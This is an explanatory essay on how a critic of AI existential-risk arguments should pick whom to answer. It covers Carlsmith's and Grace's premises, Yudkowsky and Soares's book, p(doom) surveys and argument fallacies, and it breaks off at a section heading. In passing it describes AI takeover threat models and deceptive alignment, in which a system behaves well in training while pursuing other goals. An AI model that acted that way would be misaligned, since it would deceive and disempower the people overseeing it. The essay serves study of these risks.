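# Whom should a critic of AI existential risk answer? Choosing a representative proponent

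## The argument, its proponents and the critic's choice

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, replied to critics who tell them that their work will destroy the world. They wrote that there was "no standard argument to respond to", so they answered a book instead.

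People who fear an existential catastrophe from AI disagree about how likely it is, how it would happen and what to do about it, but they share a vocabulary and something close to a common line of reasoning.

### The vocabulary

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the most detailed versions of the argument, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition he borrows from the philosopher Toby Ord. This includes extinction, but also a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a dystopia that nobody can ever leave.

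Usage is often looser than that. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They chose extinction as the main sense because public discussion focuses on it. They also list Carlsmith among the writers who give no definition, and describe his scenarios as ending in extinction. Both descriptions look mistaken, since he gives his definition in the opening lines of his report and his argument ends with humans permanently losing power, whether or not they also die. The difference matters for critics because showing that a powerful AI would have no reason to kill people rebuts a forecast of extinction but not a forecast that humans will permanently lose power.

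A superintelligence is an AI system that surpasses every human at almost every mental task, including science, planning, strategy and improving itself. This is a more demanding standard than "artificial general intelligence", a loose term for a system with roughly a human's range of abilities.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests, and alignment is the work of preventing this. Misalignment can happen because the makers fail to say what they want, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. It can also happen when the makers know exactly what they want but training produces a system that pursues a different goal.

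Misalignment could lead to AI takeover, in which AI systems take control from humans, suddenly or gradually, and humans cannot get it back. Swoboda and colleagues describe a separate way AI could cause extinction, in which malicious people use it to make biological or chemical weapons. The disputes over whom a critic should answer are mostly about takeover.

The slang term p(doom) means a person's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The number means little unless the speaker specifies the outcome, the time frame and the conditions. Carlsmith put his at about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% in May 2022, and both figures cover only catastrophes from power-seeking AI by 2070. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy the entire future of the species. He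 set no date, and this figure doesn't measure the same thing as the first two.

### The basic case

Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, put the common reasoning into premises. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, drew on her reading and on what she called countless conversations, so her outline is a composite and no single proponent wrote it. She starts by supposing that people build AI systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. With that supposition as a premise of its own, the case runs as follows:

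1. People will build superhuman AI systems.
2. Any given system of this kind is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it steers the world towards some outcome.
3. That outcome will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
4. If most such systems have bad goals, they will be able to take control of the future from humans.
5. So the future will very likely be bad.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, lists the main considerations usually offered for the first premise: some company executives openly plan to build superintelligence and stand to profit from it, AI systems may take over AI research and speed it up, and no law of physics prevents silicon minds from surpassing biological ones.

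The second premise rests partly on customer demand. A goal-directed system is more valuable than one that needs a person to direct every step, because a customer can give it an objective and leave the planning to it. Training may also produce goals that nobody asked for. Once a system has some goals, it may come under pressure to make them consistent, because inconsistency makes it do worse by its own standards. A system can have goals in this limited sense without having feelings, as a chess program does when it defends its queen and lays traps in order to win.

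The argument depends most on the third premise, for which proponents must explain why a goal that differs from ours would be deadly. Their standard answer is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals call for the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In Grace's example, one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. Both could get what they want if everything were a red cube, but they clash when energy runs short and each project needs what the other is using. She adds that it is easy to find goals that are useful at first and ruinous later. An AI told to maximise company revenue, for example, might serve the firm well for some time before it had the means to pursue revenue at society's expense. Even if people did settle on an acceptable goal, they know of no procedure for reliably giving it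 to a system.

The fourth premise can come true quickly or slowly, and Grace's outline requires only one of the two. In the quick version, an AI improves itself, uses the improvement to improve itself further, and soon far surpasses its makers. In the slow version, AI systems accumulate money, influence and resources faster than people do.

Grace set out the argument to look for holes in it, and she found many. A robot could tidy a house using a huge stock of reflexes, without searching for cleverer ways to do it or trying to control the neighbourhood. This counts against the step from "useful" to "goal-directed" in the dangerous sense. Humans also differ in their values without regarding each other's preferred futures as worthless, so an AI whose values are slightly off might be tolerable. Nobody knows how close its values would need to be. Grace presents these as gaps that someone may be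 able to fill, and they cast doubt on the word "probably" in the premises more than they refute the premises.

Other writers build the case from different parts. Carlsmith's has six premises, all dated to 2070:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works;
- there are strong incentives to build and deploy them;
- systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy;
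- some deployed systems seek power and collectively do more than a trillion dollars of damage;
- this grows until humans have permanently lost power;
- that loss is an existential catastrophe.

He assigns each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplies them: P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2), and so on to the sixth. He can therefore find every step fairly plausible and still arrive at about 5%. He puts less weight than some on explosive self-improvement, and he tries not to rely on the idea that advanced AI will act as a perfect maximiser of some quantity. Several of Grace's objections concern that idea, so they weaken her outline more than his argument.

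Some versions of the argument are more modest. The post *The basic argument for AI safety* assumes at least a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives within five years, which is a much weaker premise than a prediction that it will.

### The book and the halt

Barnett and colleagues answered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which makes a much stronger claim than any of these. Yudkowsky co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has argued for almost two decades that superintelligent AI would be lethal. Soares is MIRI's president.

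They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus).

Yudkowsky and Soares reach their conclusion by strengthening the basic case. They argue that engineers grow AI models more than they design them: training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the finished system will do. Training a system to succeed gives it wants, but these are unlikely to be the ones its trainers had in mind. Evolution, for example, favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and it produced creatures that crave ice cream. A superintelligence with such unintended wants would see little use in keeping people around, and in a conflict humanity would fare like a cavalry regiment of 1825 against a modern army. Engineers could not learn from their failures,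 because they can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work on the first try with a system that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares leave almost no room for escape, whereas Grace used the words "likely" and "probably".

The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, finds two further premises that the book depends on but barely defends. One is that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence that answers questions well but has no long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

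The book's title also drops the thesis's conditions about current techniques. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (the initials are the book's), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was "quite sympathetic" to the claim with its conditions but had a "huge problem" with the authors moving back and forth between the two versions.

Because of this thesis, Yudkowsky and Soares demand an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research and development that could lead to superintelligence. MIRI's governance researchers published a draft of such a treaty in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the main terms. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. Inspectors would monitor training runs that use more than 10²² arithmetic operations, and signatories would prohibit runs above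 10²⁴. OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, over ten times the proposed limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility.

Enforcement starts with trade restrictions and sanctions. It extends to narrowly targeted cyber or military action against facilities developing superintelligence, in emergencies or after states have exhausted the alternatives. Medical diagnosis, industrial automation and other narrow uses of AI would stay legal. MIRI calls its *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* a starting point and admits that its members are not policy experts.

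### Pessimists, moderates and critics

The book's central claim, here called the pessimistic thesis, is that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. The moderate thesis is that an AI-caused existential catastrophe is a substantial risk but far from certain. The philosopher William MacAskill, for example, called the risk of AI takeover "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)" in a comment on the post *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A pessimist holds the pessimistic thesis, and a moderate holds only the moderate one. Both are proponents, since both argue that the risk is high enough to demand serious action. A critic argues that the case fails, or that it does not justify such action.

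The people who matter most in the dispute are these:

- Yudkowsky and Soares, pessimists, who want the enforced halt.
- MacAskill, a moderate and a founder of the effective altruism movement, who favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" response made up of many technical and political measures.
- Shlegeris, a moderate who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares and now expects more from incremental measures than from a ban.
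- Carlsmith, a moderate who left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help the AI company Anthropic design the character of its Claude models.
- Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize, critics, who expect developers to make AI safe by testing it, finding faults and correcting them.

MacAskill and Shlegeris both wrote against the book, but that does not make them critics of the case for AI risk. Shlegeris says he would be "entirely on board" with the weaker claim that humanity's survival is uncertain and that AI developers are not on track to justify confidence in their systems.

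Other writers define these labels differently. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* uses "pessimist" for anyone with a p(doom) above 50%. "Moderate" describes a person's estimate of the risk and implies little about their politics. Carlsmith thinks that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including his own employer, to develop superintelligence in the present state of knowledge. The pessimistic thesis is conditional, so a person can accept it without having a high p(doom). The reviewer at The Argument guesses that the leading laboratories will fall well short of a general superintelligence, and describes this position as accepting the book's title while betting that nobody will manage to build one.

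Critics need to guard against bias even when summarizing a proponent's view. MacAskill gave Yudkowsky and Soares's book to an AI model, GPT-5 Pro, and had it summarize their argument to keep his own biases out.

### Whom to answer

A target is the person, text or version of the argument that a critic chooses to answer. Barnett and his colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, chose Yudkowsky and Soares because they consider Yudkowsky the community's central figure and the pair's book the nearest thing to a canonical text. Even if their reply completely refuted the pessimistic thesis, MacAskill could still put the risk of takeover between 1% and 40%, and Carlsmith could still defend the six-premise argument he wrote four years before the book came out. If they had refuted Carlsmith instead, Yudkowsky and Soares could have replied that their own argument was different. Whom, then, must a critic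 answer before claiming to have answered "the case for AI risk"?

The critic could owe an answer to the most influential, the most typical or the strongest version of the argument. The most influential version is the one that does most to move the public, lawmakers and donors. The most typical is the one that proponents most commonly hold. The strongest is the one that is hardest to refute, whoever holds it and however few people have heard of it.

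## How far concerned researchers disagree

A proponent's p(doom) is a poor guide to what they think would cause a catastrophe or what they want done about it, so a critic cannot choose whom to answer by that number alone.

### Two outlooks among AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which Field ran the project.

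Respondents used a five-point scale to rate nine statements that Field had taken from common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. The answers tended to form two groups, which Field calls the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" perspectives. People who thought that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks and that humans can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

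These are correlations between opinions, and many respondents held views from both camps. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Since the two figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both.

The respondents who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. Field asked how well they knew terms such as instrumental convergence and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

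The data do not fully support that reading. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it, and safety researchers do so for a living. Field's own experiment is evidence against the idea that ignorance explains much. Each respondent read one of four short texts, ranging from a dramatic forecast of superintelligence to an ordinary news story that did not mention existential risk, and then rated the statements again. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people had read.

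### What the surveys asked

Field reports no average p(doom). The main source for one is still a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, who also wrote the composite outline of the basic case. The 2,778 participants had all published at leading AI venues, and most answered one of three questions about extinction. Grace and her colleagues published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and later in a journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Grace ran another round in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method lists its results as "coming soon".

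Two surveys from early 2026 put similar questions to very different groups. The organisers of a summit for leaders in existential-risk work polled attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote the book and gave the talk.

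| Who answered | Probability of what | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 16.2% | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 19.4% | 10% |
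| 59 leaders in existential-risk work, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 34% | 25% |
| 89 people at the Harvard talk, March 2026, beforehand | Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 50.5% | 40–60% |
| The same 89 people, afterwards | The same | 56.9% | 60–80% |

The median in the third row of the table is twice as high as in the others. This is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. A critic who says that researchers put the risk at 5% and a proponent who says 10% can both be quoting the same survey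 correctly.

The means are also much higher than the medians, because a minority gave very high answers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) re-examined the 1,321 answers in the first row and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. With a spread that wide, neither the mean nor the median describes a view that most researchers hold.

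Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to the survey itself. He was one of about 20,000 researchers whom Grace's team invited, and he declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thinks many of the questions take the existential-risk point of view for granted. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, so refusals like his could have skewed the results, but the published averages don't show by how much.

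An open question avoids this problem, and it gives a very different impression. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, and only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam's piece on the survey, concludes that they mostly are not. But the London team measured priorities, while Grace's team measured probabilities, and a researcher can consistently put extinction at 5% and worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

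The 2026 figures need at least as much care. The summit question did not mention AI, though most attendees presumably had it in mind. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and one critic of the survey guessed that the circle it drew on accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

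The Harvard audience consisted mainly of non-specialists who had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they answered on the assumption that nobody would restrain the AI companies. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. These results are some evidence about persuasion, but very little about what proponents believe.

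Asking a chatbot is not a reliable way to find a representative estimate. Kauk put Grace's general question to 241 language models, which gave a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Nearly a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. Kauk warns that their answers may suggest a consensus that does not exist among humans.

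### One person, several numbers

The figures that individuals give are no easier to compare. These are statements by the people themselves:

- Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade, according to a BBC report carried in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).
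- Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, in an online discussion of the summit survey.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 10–25% for "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The quotation appears without a time limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).
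- Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whom the same paper quotes, said in 2023 that there was a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic".

Shlegeris's 35% is for takeover, while Hubinger's threshold, less than a third as high, is for extinction, so the two can't be compared directly. Shlegeris added that he mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow a takeover. Greenblatt guesses that literal human extinction would then be about 25% likely over 300 years. If Shlegeris accepted that figure exactly, his probability of a takeover that leads to extinction would be 0.35 × 0.25, or about 9%. That is close to Hubinger's threshold, although the deaths could come much later.

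Conditional probabilities cause similar confusion. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) separate the overall probability of extinction this century from the probability of extinction if "transformative" AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Suppose someone thinks such AI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 20% chance of wiping out humanity if it does. Their p(doom) from this source is 10%, but a journalist could accurately quote them as saying 20%.

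The views attributed to Paul Christiano, who used to run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, vary widely. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list his estimate as 46%, without giving an outcome or date. A participant in a debate on LessWrong, a forum where many proponents write, described his estimate as modest for the period soon after human-level AI, rising to 40% later. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano said in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He may have changed his mind about the near term, but even before that statement, a critic could have made him seem moderate or alarmed by quoting an estimate without its time span.

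Second-hand lists make the disagreement harder to measure, because figures for the same person vary between sources. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to speak about AI risk, at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts him at 50%. Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic, is below 0.01% in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, but Field cites a statement of his that puts the figure below 1%. Roman Yampolskiy, one of the most pessimistic researchers, is at 99% in Field's paper and 99.9% in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which is the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance that humanity survives.

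### What they fear

Proponents with similar probabilities can expect quite different catastrophes. In *Five clusters of alignment researchers*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo sorted the people who work on alignment into groups:

- The MIRI cluster, around Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks that doom is very likely. It fears instrumental convergence and deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training while it pursues other goals.
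- The structural risk cluster, with Dan Hendrycks, David Krueger and Andrew Critch, also thinks that doom is more likely than not. Its members worry about interactions between many AI systems and about pressures in society that favour dangerous ones.
- The Constellation cluster takes its name from a shared office and includes Christiano and Shlegeris. It is more optimistic than the first two, and it concentrates on AI systems that seek power.
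- The prosaic cluster, with Amodei, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, relies on experiments with existing systems and tends to distrust theoretical arguments. It generally expects advanced AI soon.
- The mainstream cluster, with Scott Aaronson and David Bau, is closest to ordinary machine-learning research. It usually worries more about people misusing AI than about misaligned AI, though it worries about both.

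Ngo warned that any such division loses a lot of detail, and he asked readers not to exaggerate the differences. His scheme also mixes what people fear with how they work. The prosaic cluster, for example, differs from the others in its method but not in the catastrophe it fears. He treated the clusters as roughly equal in size "on a gut level", which would make the one around Yudkowsky and Soares about a fifth of the field.

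The difference between the first two clusters matters most here because both expect doom. Grey and Segerie retell a story by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that illustrates the structural cluster's concern. Companies automate one department at a time because it saves money. An automated steel maker stops buying from human suppliers because they take hours to quote a price, while automated ones take seconds. Managers cannot keep up with the decisions, so their companies automate management too. A firm that insists on human approval loses business to firms that do not, and a country that requires it loses industry to other countries. Eventually, machines run an economy that no longer depends on people, and nobody can switch it off without causing a collapse.

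Growiec and Prettner treat two routes as forms of AI takeover. People may hand over their decisions to stay competitive, or an AI may take control in pursuit of its own goals. The first route doesn't require an AI to deceive its makers or plan a coup, so a proof that trained systems never scheme against their makers would address only the second.

A third worry is that a small group of people will use AI to seize power. When the summit organisers asked where the field should put more resources, 43 of the 59 respondents chose "more" or "much more" for AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly towards fewer resources for misaligned AI takeover, the central danger of the basic case, although those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more. Because the question was about additional effort, respondents may still have feared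 misaligned AI but thought it less neglected.

### What they want done

The clearest contrast over remedies is between Yudkowsky and Soares's enforced international halt and MacAskill's "everything and the kitchen sink". The halt is a single measure that has to work almost everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires coordination among "all relevant companies and governments", since one developer outside the agreement could still build what it forbids. MacAskill's many measures may each reduce the risk somewhat, and if one fails, the others may still work.

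People who assign a higher probability to AI catastrophe do not always favor stronger measures against it. One commenter on an effective altruism forum, who admitted that others there consider such views extreme, wanted a total pause on AI development for more than 50 years, enforced through international law, if the risk of extinction from AI in the next century exceeded 0.01%. The low end of MacAskill's range for AI takeover, 1%, is a hundred times that threshold. Shlegeris, on the other hand, puts the chance of takeover within a decade at about 35% and still expects more from incremental measures than from a ban.

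The pessimists' case for the halt also draws on moderates' probabilities. To show that the danger is widely recognised, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites Bengio's 20% and Amodei's 10–25%. It cites the 2023 survey as well, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks.

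Growiec and Prettner give a formal reason why this can make sense. They model a benevolent planner who weighs the wealth that transformative AI could bring against the chance that it kills everyone. With a realistic aversion to risk, each increase in wealth adds less to people's welfare, so even enormous wealth can justify only a limited risk. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce a small risk of extinction, and might prefer never to build the technology if some risk remained. Building it despite the risk is the better choice only if the model puts no upper limit on the welfare that wealth can bring.

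How long a pause should last also depends on how much safer each extra year makes the world. Another participant in the same forum discussion estimated that someone who gives great weight to future generations should keep waiting until a further year of delay reduces p(doom) by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. On the same estimate, someone who counts only the people alive now should stop waiting sooner, when the reduction falls to around one percentage point a year, because those people lose the benefits of AI while they wait. Two proponents who agree on the level of risk could therefore disagree for decades about when to go ahead.

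Support for slowing down is common among AI researchers in general. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Field's smaller sample, most of the safety researchers wanted people to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists "eventually, but not soon". These researchers favoured a delay, and many of them would presumably reject the permanent pause that the forum commenter wanted.

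### Where sceptics and proponents overlap

Some people who argue against the case for doom give probabilities that a proponent could adopt. Zoellner, in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, calls his own p(doom) of 2–20% "very low" compared with that of most people on LessWrong. He dismisses long lists of reasons for doom altogether. He gives the simple argument that powerful systems can do unpredictable things one "bit" of evidence, enough to double the odds. He says this argument would raise the 13% on an online prediction market only to 30%, even if the people betting there had never heard it. Doubling the odds actually gives about 23%, but both figures are above the top of his own range.

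Zoellner's readers were puzzled by the word "low". One asked whether he was still "quite worried", and another said that at 2–20%, AI was still the most important thing in the world. Zoellner's whole range falls within the 1–40% MacAskill gave for AI takeover in his dispute with MIRI's Rob Bensinger.

Matthew Barnett, one of the Mechanize founders who answered the book, is a harder case because he is a critic by any standard. In an earlier reply to MIRI, he put the chance of doom this century below 20% if there is no global pause, and said several people at MIRI put it above 80%. His estimate could therefore be 10%, which would make him more worried than a moderate at the bottom of MacAskill's range.

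Barnett is a critic because of his view of what the risk justifies. He thinks AI will most likely be very good for people alive today, so he counts a shutdown as a serious harm, and he considers MIRI's arguments too informal to support one. He also disagrees about what would count as a catastrophe. When he asked other forum users for a representative text to criticise, he wrote that a benign "AI takeover" was very likely even if alignment succeeded. A proponent who forecasts a disastrous loss of human control may be predicting an event that Barnett also expects but does not mind.

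## When choosing a weak opponent counts as misrepresentation

Proponents disagree so widely that almost any belief a critic attributes to them will be wrong about somebody. A critic who says MacAskill thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone is wrong. Attributing that view to "people who worry about AI" is harder to judge, because Yudkowsky and Soares do hold it. Philosophers who study everyday argument have named several ways to misrepresent an opposing side, and a critic can commit one of them while quoting every opponent accurately.

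### Straw, weak, hollow and iron men

A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's position, which a critic refutes in place of the real one. Walton (1996), in *The straw man fallacy*, takes three conditions from a textbook by Johnson and Blair: the critic attributes a position to someone, that person holds a different one, and the critic attacks the attributed position as though the person held it. In Walton's example, Bob takes a moderate "green" view of industrial pollution. Arlene replies that people like him want to make the planet pristine again, which would mean abolishing private property and manufacturing. Her reply attacks a straw man because Bob doesn't want that, even though some radical environmentalists may.

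A weak man is a real but weak argument or proponent that a critic refutes as if that answered the whole opposing side. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) introduced the idea, and *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (Ribeiro, 2008) summarises their distinction. A critic commits the "representation form" of the fallacy by misstating the strength of a particular argument, and the "selection form" by picking a relatively weak opponent and so misstating the strength of the opposition in general.

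In *Don't Feed the Trolls*, Aikin and Casey (2014) illustrate the weak man with an argument about local food. A supporter says that local produce needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, travels a shorter distance and keeps local farms in business. Her critic replies that the fuel savings in transport are tiny and that the whole movement is therefore ludicrous. He may be right about the fuel, but he has not answered her other reasons.

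*The weak man*, a post on The Non Sequitur, a blog about bad arguments, compares the two forms to ways of beating Mike Tyson. Using a straw man is like beating up someone else with the same name, while using a weak man is like drugging the real boxer before fighting him.

A hollow man is an invented position that a critic attributes to vaguely identified opponents. Aikin and Casey described this form in 2011, and they treat phrases such as "some say" as a warning sign. Their example is a 2012 Wall Street Journal column by Peggy Noonan. She wrote that "some left-wing men" think their support for abortion rights entitles them to insult women in public life, and she made up a speech in which they say so. She named none of these men, so readers couldn't check whether any of them held this view.

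An iron man is a stronger argument substituted for the one an opponent made. For example, a student tells his professor that he can't make sense of John Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing anything about themselves. The student doesn't see how they could know what they would want. The professor answers as if the student had made a subtle point about how social relations shape a person. The student hadn't, but the reply shows him how to improve. Steelmanning, the practice of answering the best version of an opposing argument, produces an iron man whenever the critic has to build that version.

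### When picking a weak target is unfair

Aikin and Casey argue that none of these moves is a fallacy in itself. In one of their examples, two people are discussing arguments against gay marriage, and one mentions a blogger who wrote that if gay people could marry, nothing would stop him from marrying his box turtle. She has chosen the weakest argument available, but she has not suggested that it is the best her opponents can offer, and dealing with it first may improve the discussion. Logic textbooks also contain many silly arguments that few people would make, because such examples make the form of a mistake easier to learn.

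Choosing a weak opponent becomes a fallacy when the critic uses it to end the argument too early and to make the other side look incompetent. The critic of local food did both when he ignored the remaining reasons and called the movement "loco". Aikin and Casey join the two effects with "and", but either one can mislead on its own. A polite critic who defeats one argument and then declares the question settled has still ignored the other arguments.

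Talisse and Aikin observe, in a passage that a reader quoted on The Non Sequitur, that a critic who uses this tactic "relies on the ignorance of her audience". People who know the better arguments will notice that the critic has left them out, so a weak man is likely to do more damage in a newspaper column about AI than in a debate between specialists.

The blog post *Straw Man and Weak Man* (2008) disputes that this is a fallacy. It calls it a strategy, often faulty and sometimes misleading, and reserves the word "fallacy" for errors of reasoning. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because The Non Sequitur accepts that a critic may defeat a bad argument that someone really made, unless the critic claims to have defeated a stronger one. The error of reasoning is to conclude that the proponents' case fails because that one argument fails.

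*Straw Man and Weak Man* also counts an oversimplification as an ordinary straw man only if refuting it has no bearing on the original position. By this test, a critic who rounds "almost certainly" up to "certainly" is careless, but hasn't attacked a straw man if the objection works just as well against near-certainty. A critic who rounds a 10% risk up to a certainty and then argues that humanity might survive has attacked one, because that argument refutes the certainty but has no bearing on the 10% risk.

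The simplest precaution is to say exactly who the target is. The Non Sequitur's *Behind every weak argument there's a strong one* describes a critic who singles out some members of a large group with mixed beliefs. This is not a weak man, because the critic identifies them as a subset and draws no conclusions about the rest. Barnett and colleagues meet the first condition by naming the book they are answering. They would fail the second if they treated the book's defects as a reason to dismiss Carlsmith.

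### When improving an argument misleads

Improving an opponent's argument seems generous, and there are good reasons to do it. A critic learns more from a strong opponent, and people who express themselves badly may still have a point. Even so, Aikin and Casey give four rough conditions under which an iron man is a fallacy:

- The argument is clearly unlikely to be relevant or successful, even after repair.
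- Repairing and answering it would take more time than people have, and they have more important things to discuss.
- Answering this speaker in this setting would encourage more bad arguments, even if there is plenty of time.
- The repair makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

The damage to earlier critics is the most serious of these problems, because they are misrepresented despite having done nothing wrong. Aikin and Casey take their example from a 2012 television interview. Lesley Stahl asked Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, how his party's refusal to raise taxes fitted with Ronald Reagan's having raised them. Cantor denied that Reagan ever had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that Reagan's tax cuts were larger than his tax increases. This claim was more defensible than Cantor's, but substituting it for his made Stahl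 look dishonest when she had her facts right.

The same thing can happen in arguments about AI. Suppose a critic objects that Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown in their book that everyone would die. A sympathetic reader replies that the real worry is a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is too high. That claim deserves an answer, but if the reader presents it as what Yudkowsky and Soares meant, the critic seems to have attacked a position nobody holds.

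Yudkowsky himself rules out this milder reading. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* quotes his Time magazine article, in which he called everyone's death the most likely result and added that he did not mean "maybe possibly".

Sometimes the repair turns an assertion into a question. The Non Sequitur cites Donald Trump's claim that millions of undocumented immigrants voted in the 2016 election. When an interviewer objected that there was no evidence, Trump replied that he was forming a committee to study the problem. A study might have been reasonable, but the critics had asked for evidence of something he had already asserted. A proponent does much the same when they answer an objection to "AI will kill everyone" by asking whether the risk at least deserves research.

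Better arguments can also hide people's actual reasons. Crooked Timber's *The Steelwool Scrub* (2019) complains about this in disputes over same-sex marriage, where someone can always find a scholar to supply an elaborate natural law argument in place of the more common objections. In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, Aikin and Casey (2016) conclude from such cases that open-mindedness has limits.

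### How many people hold the view

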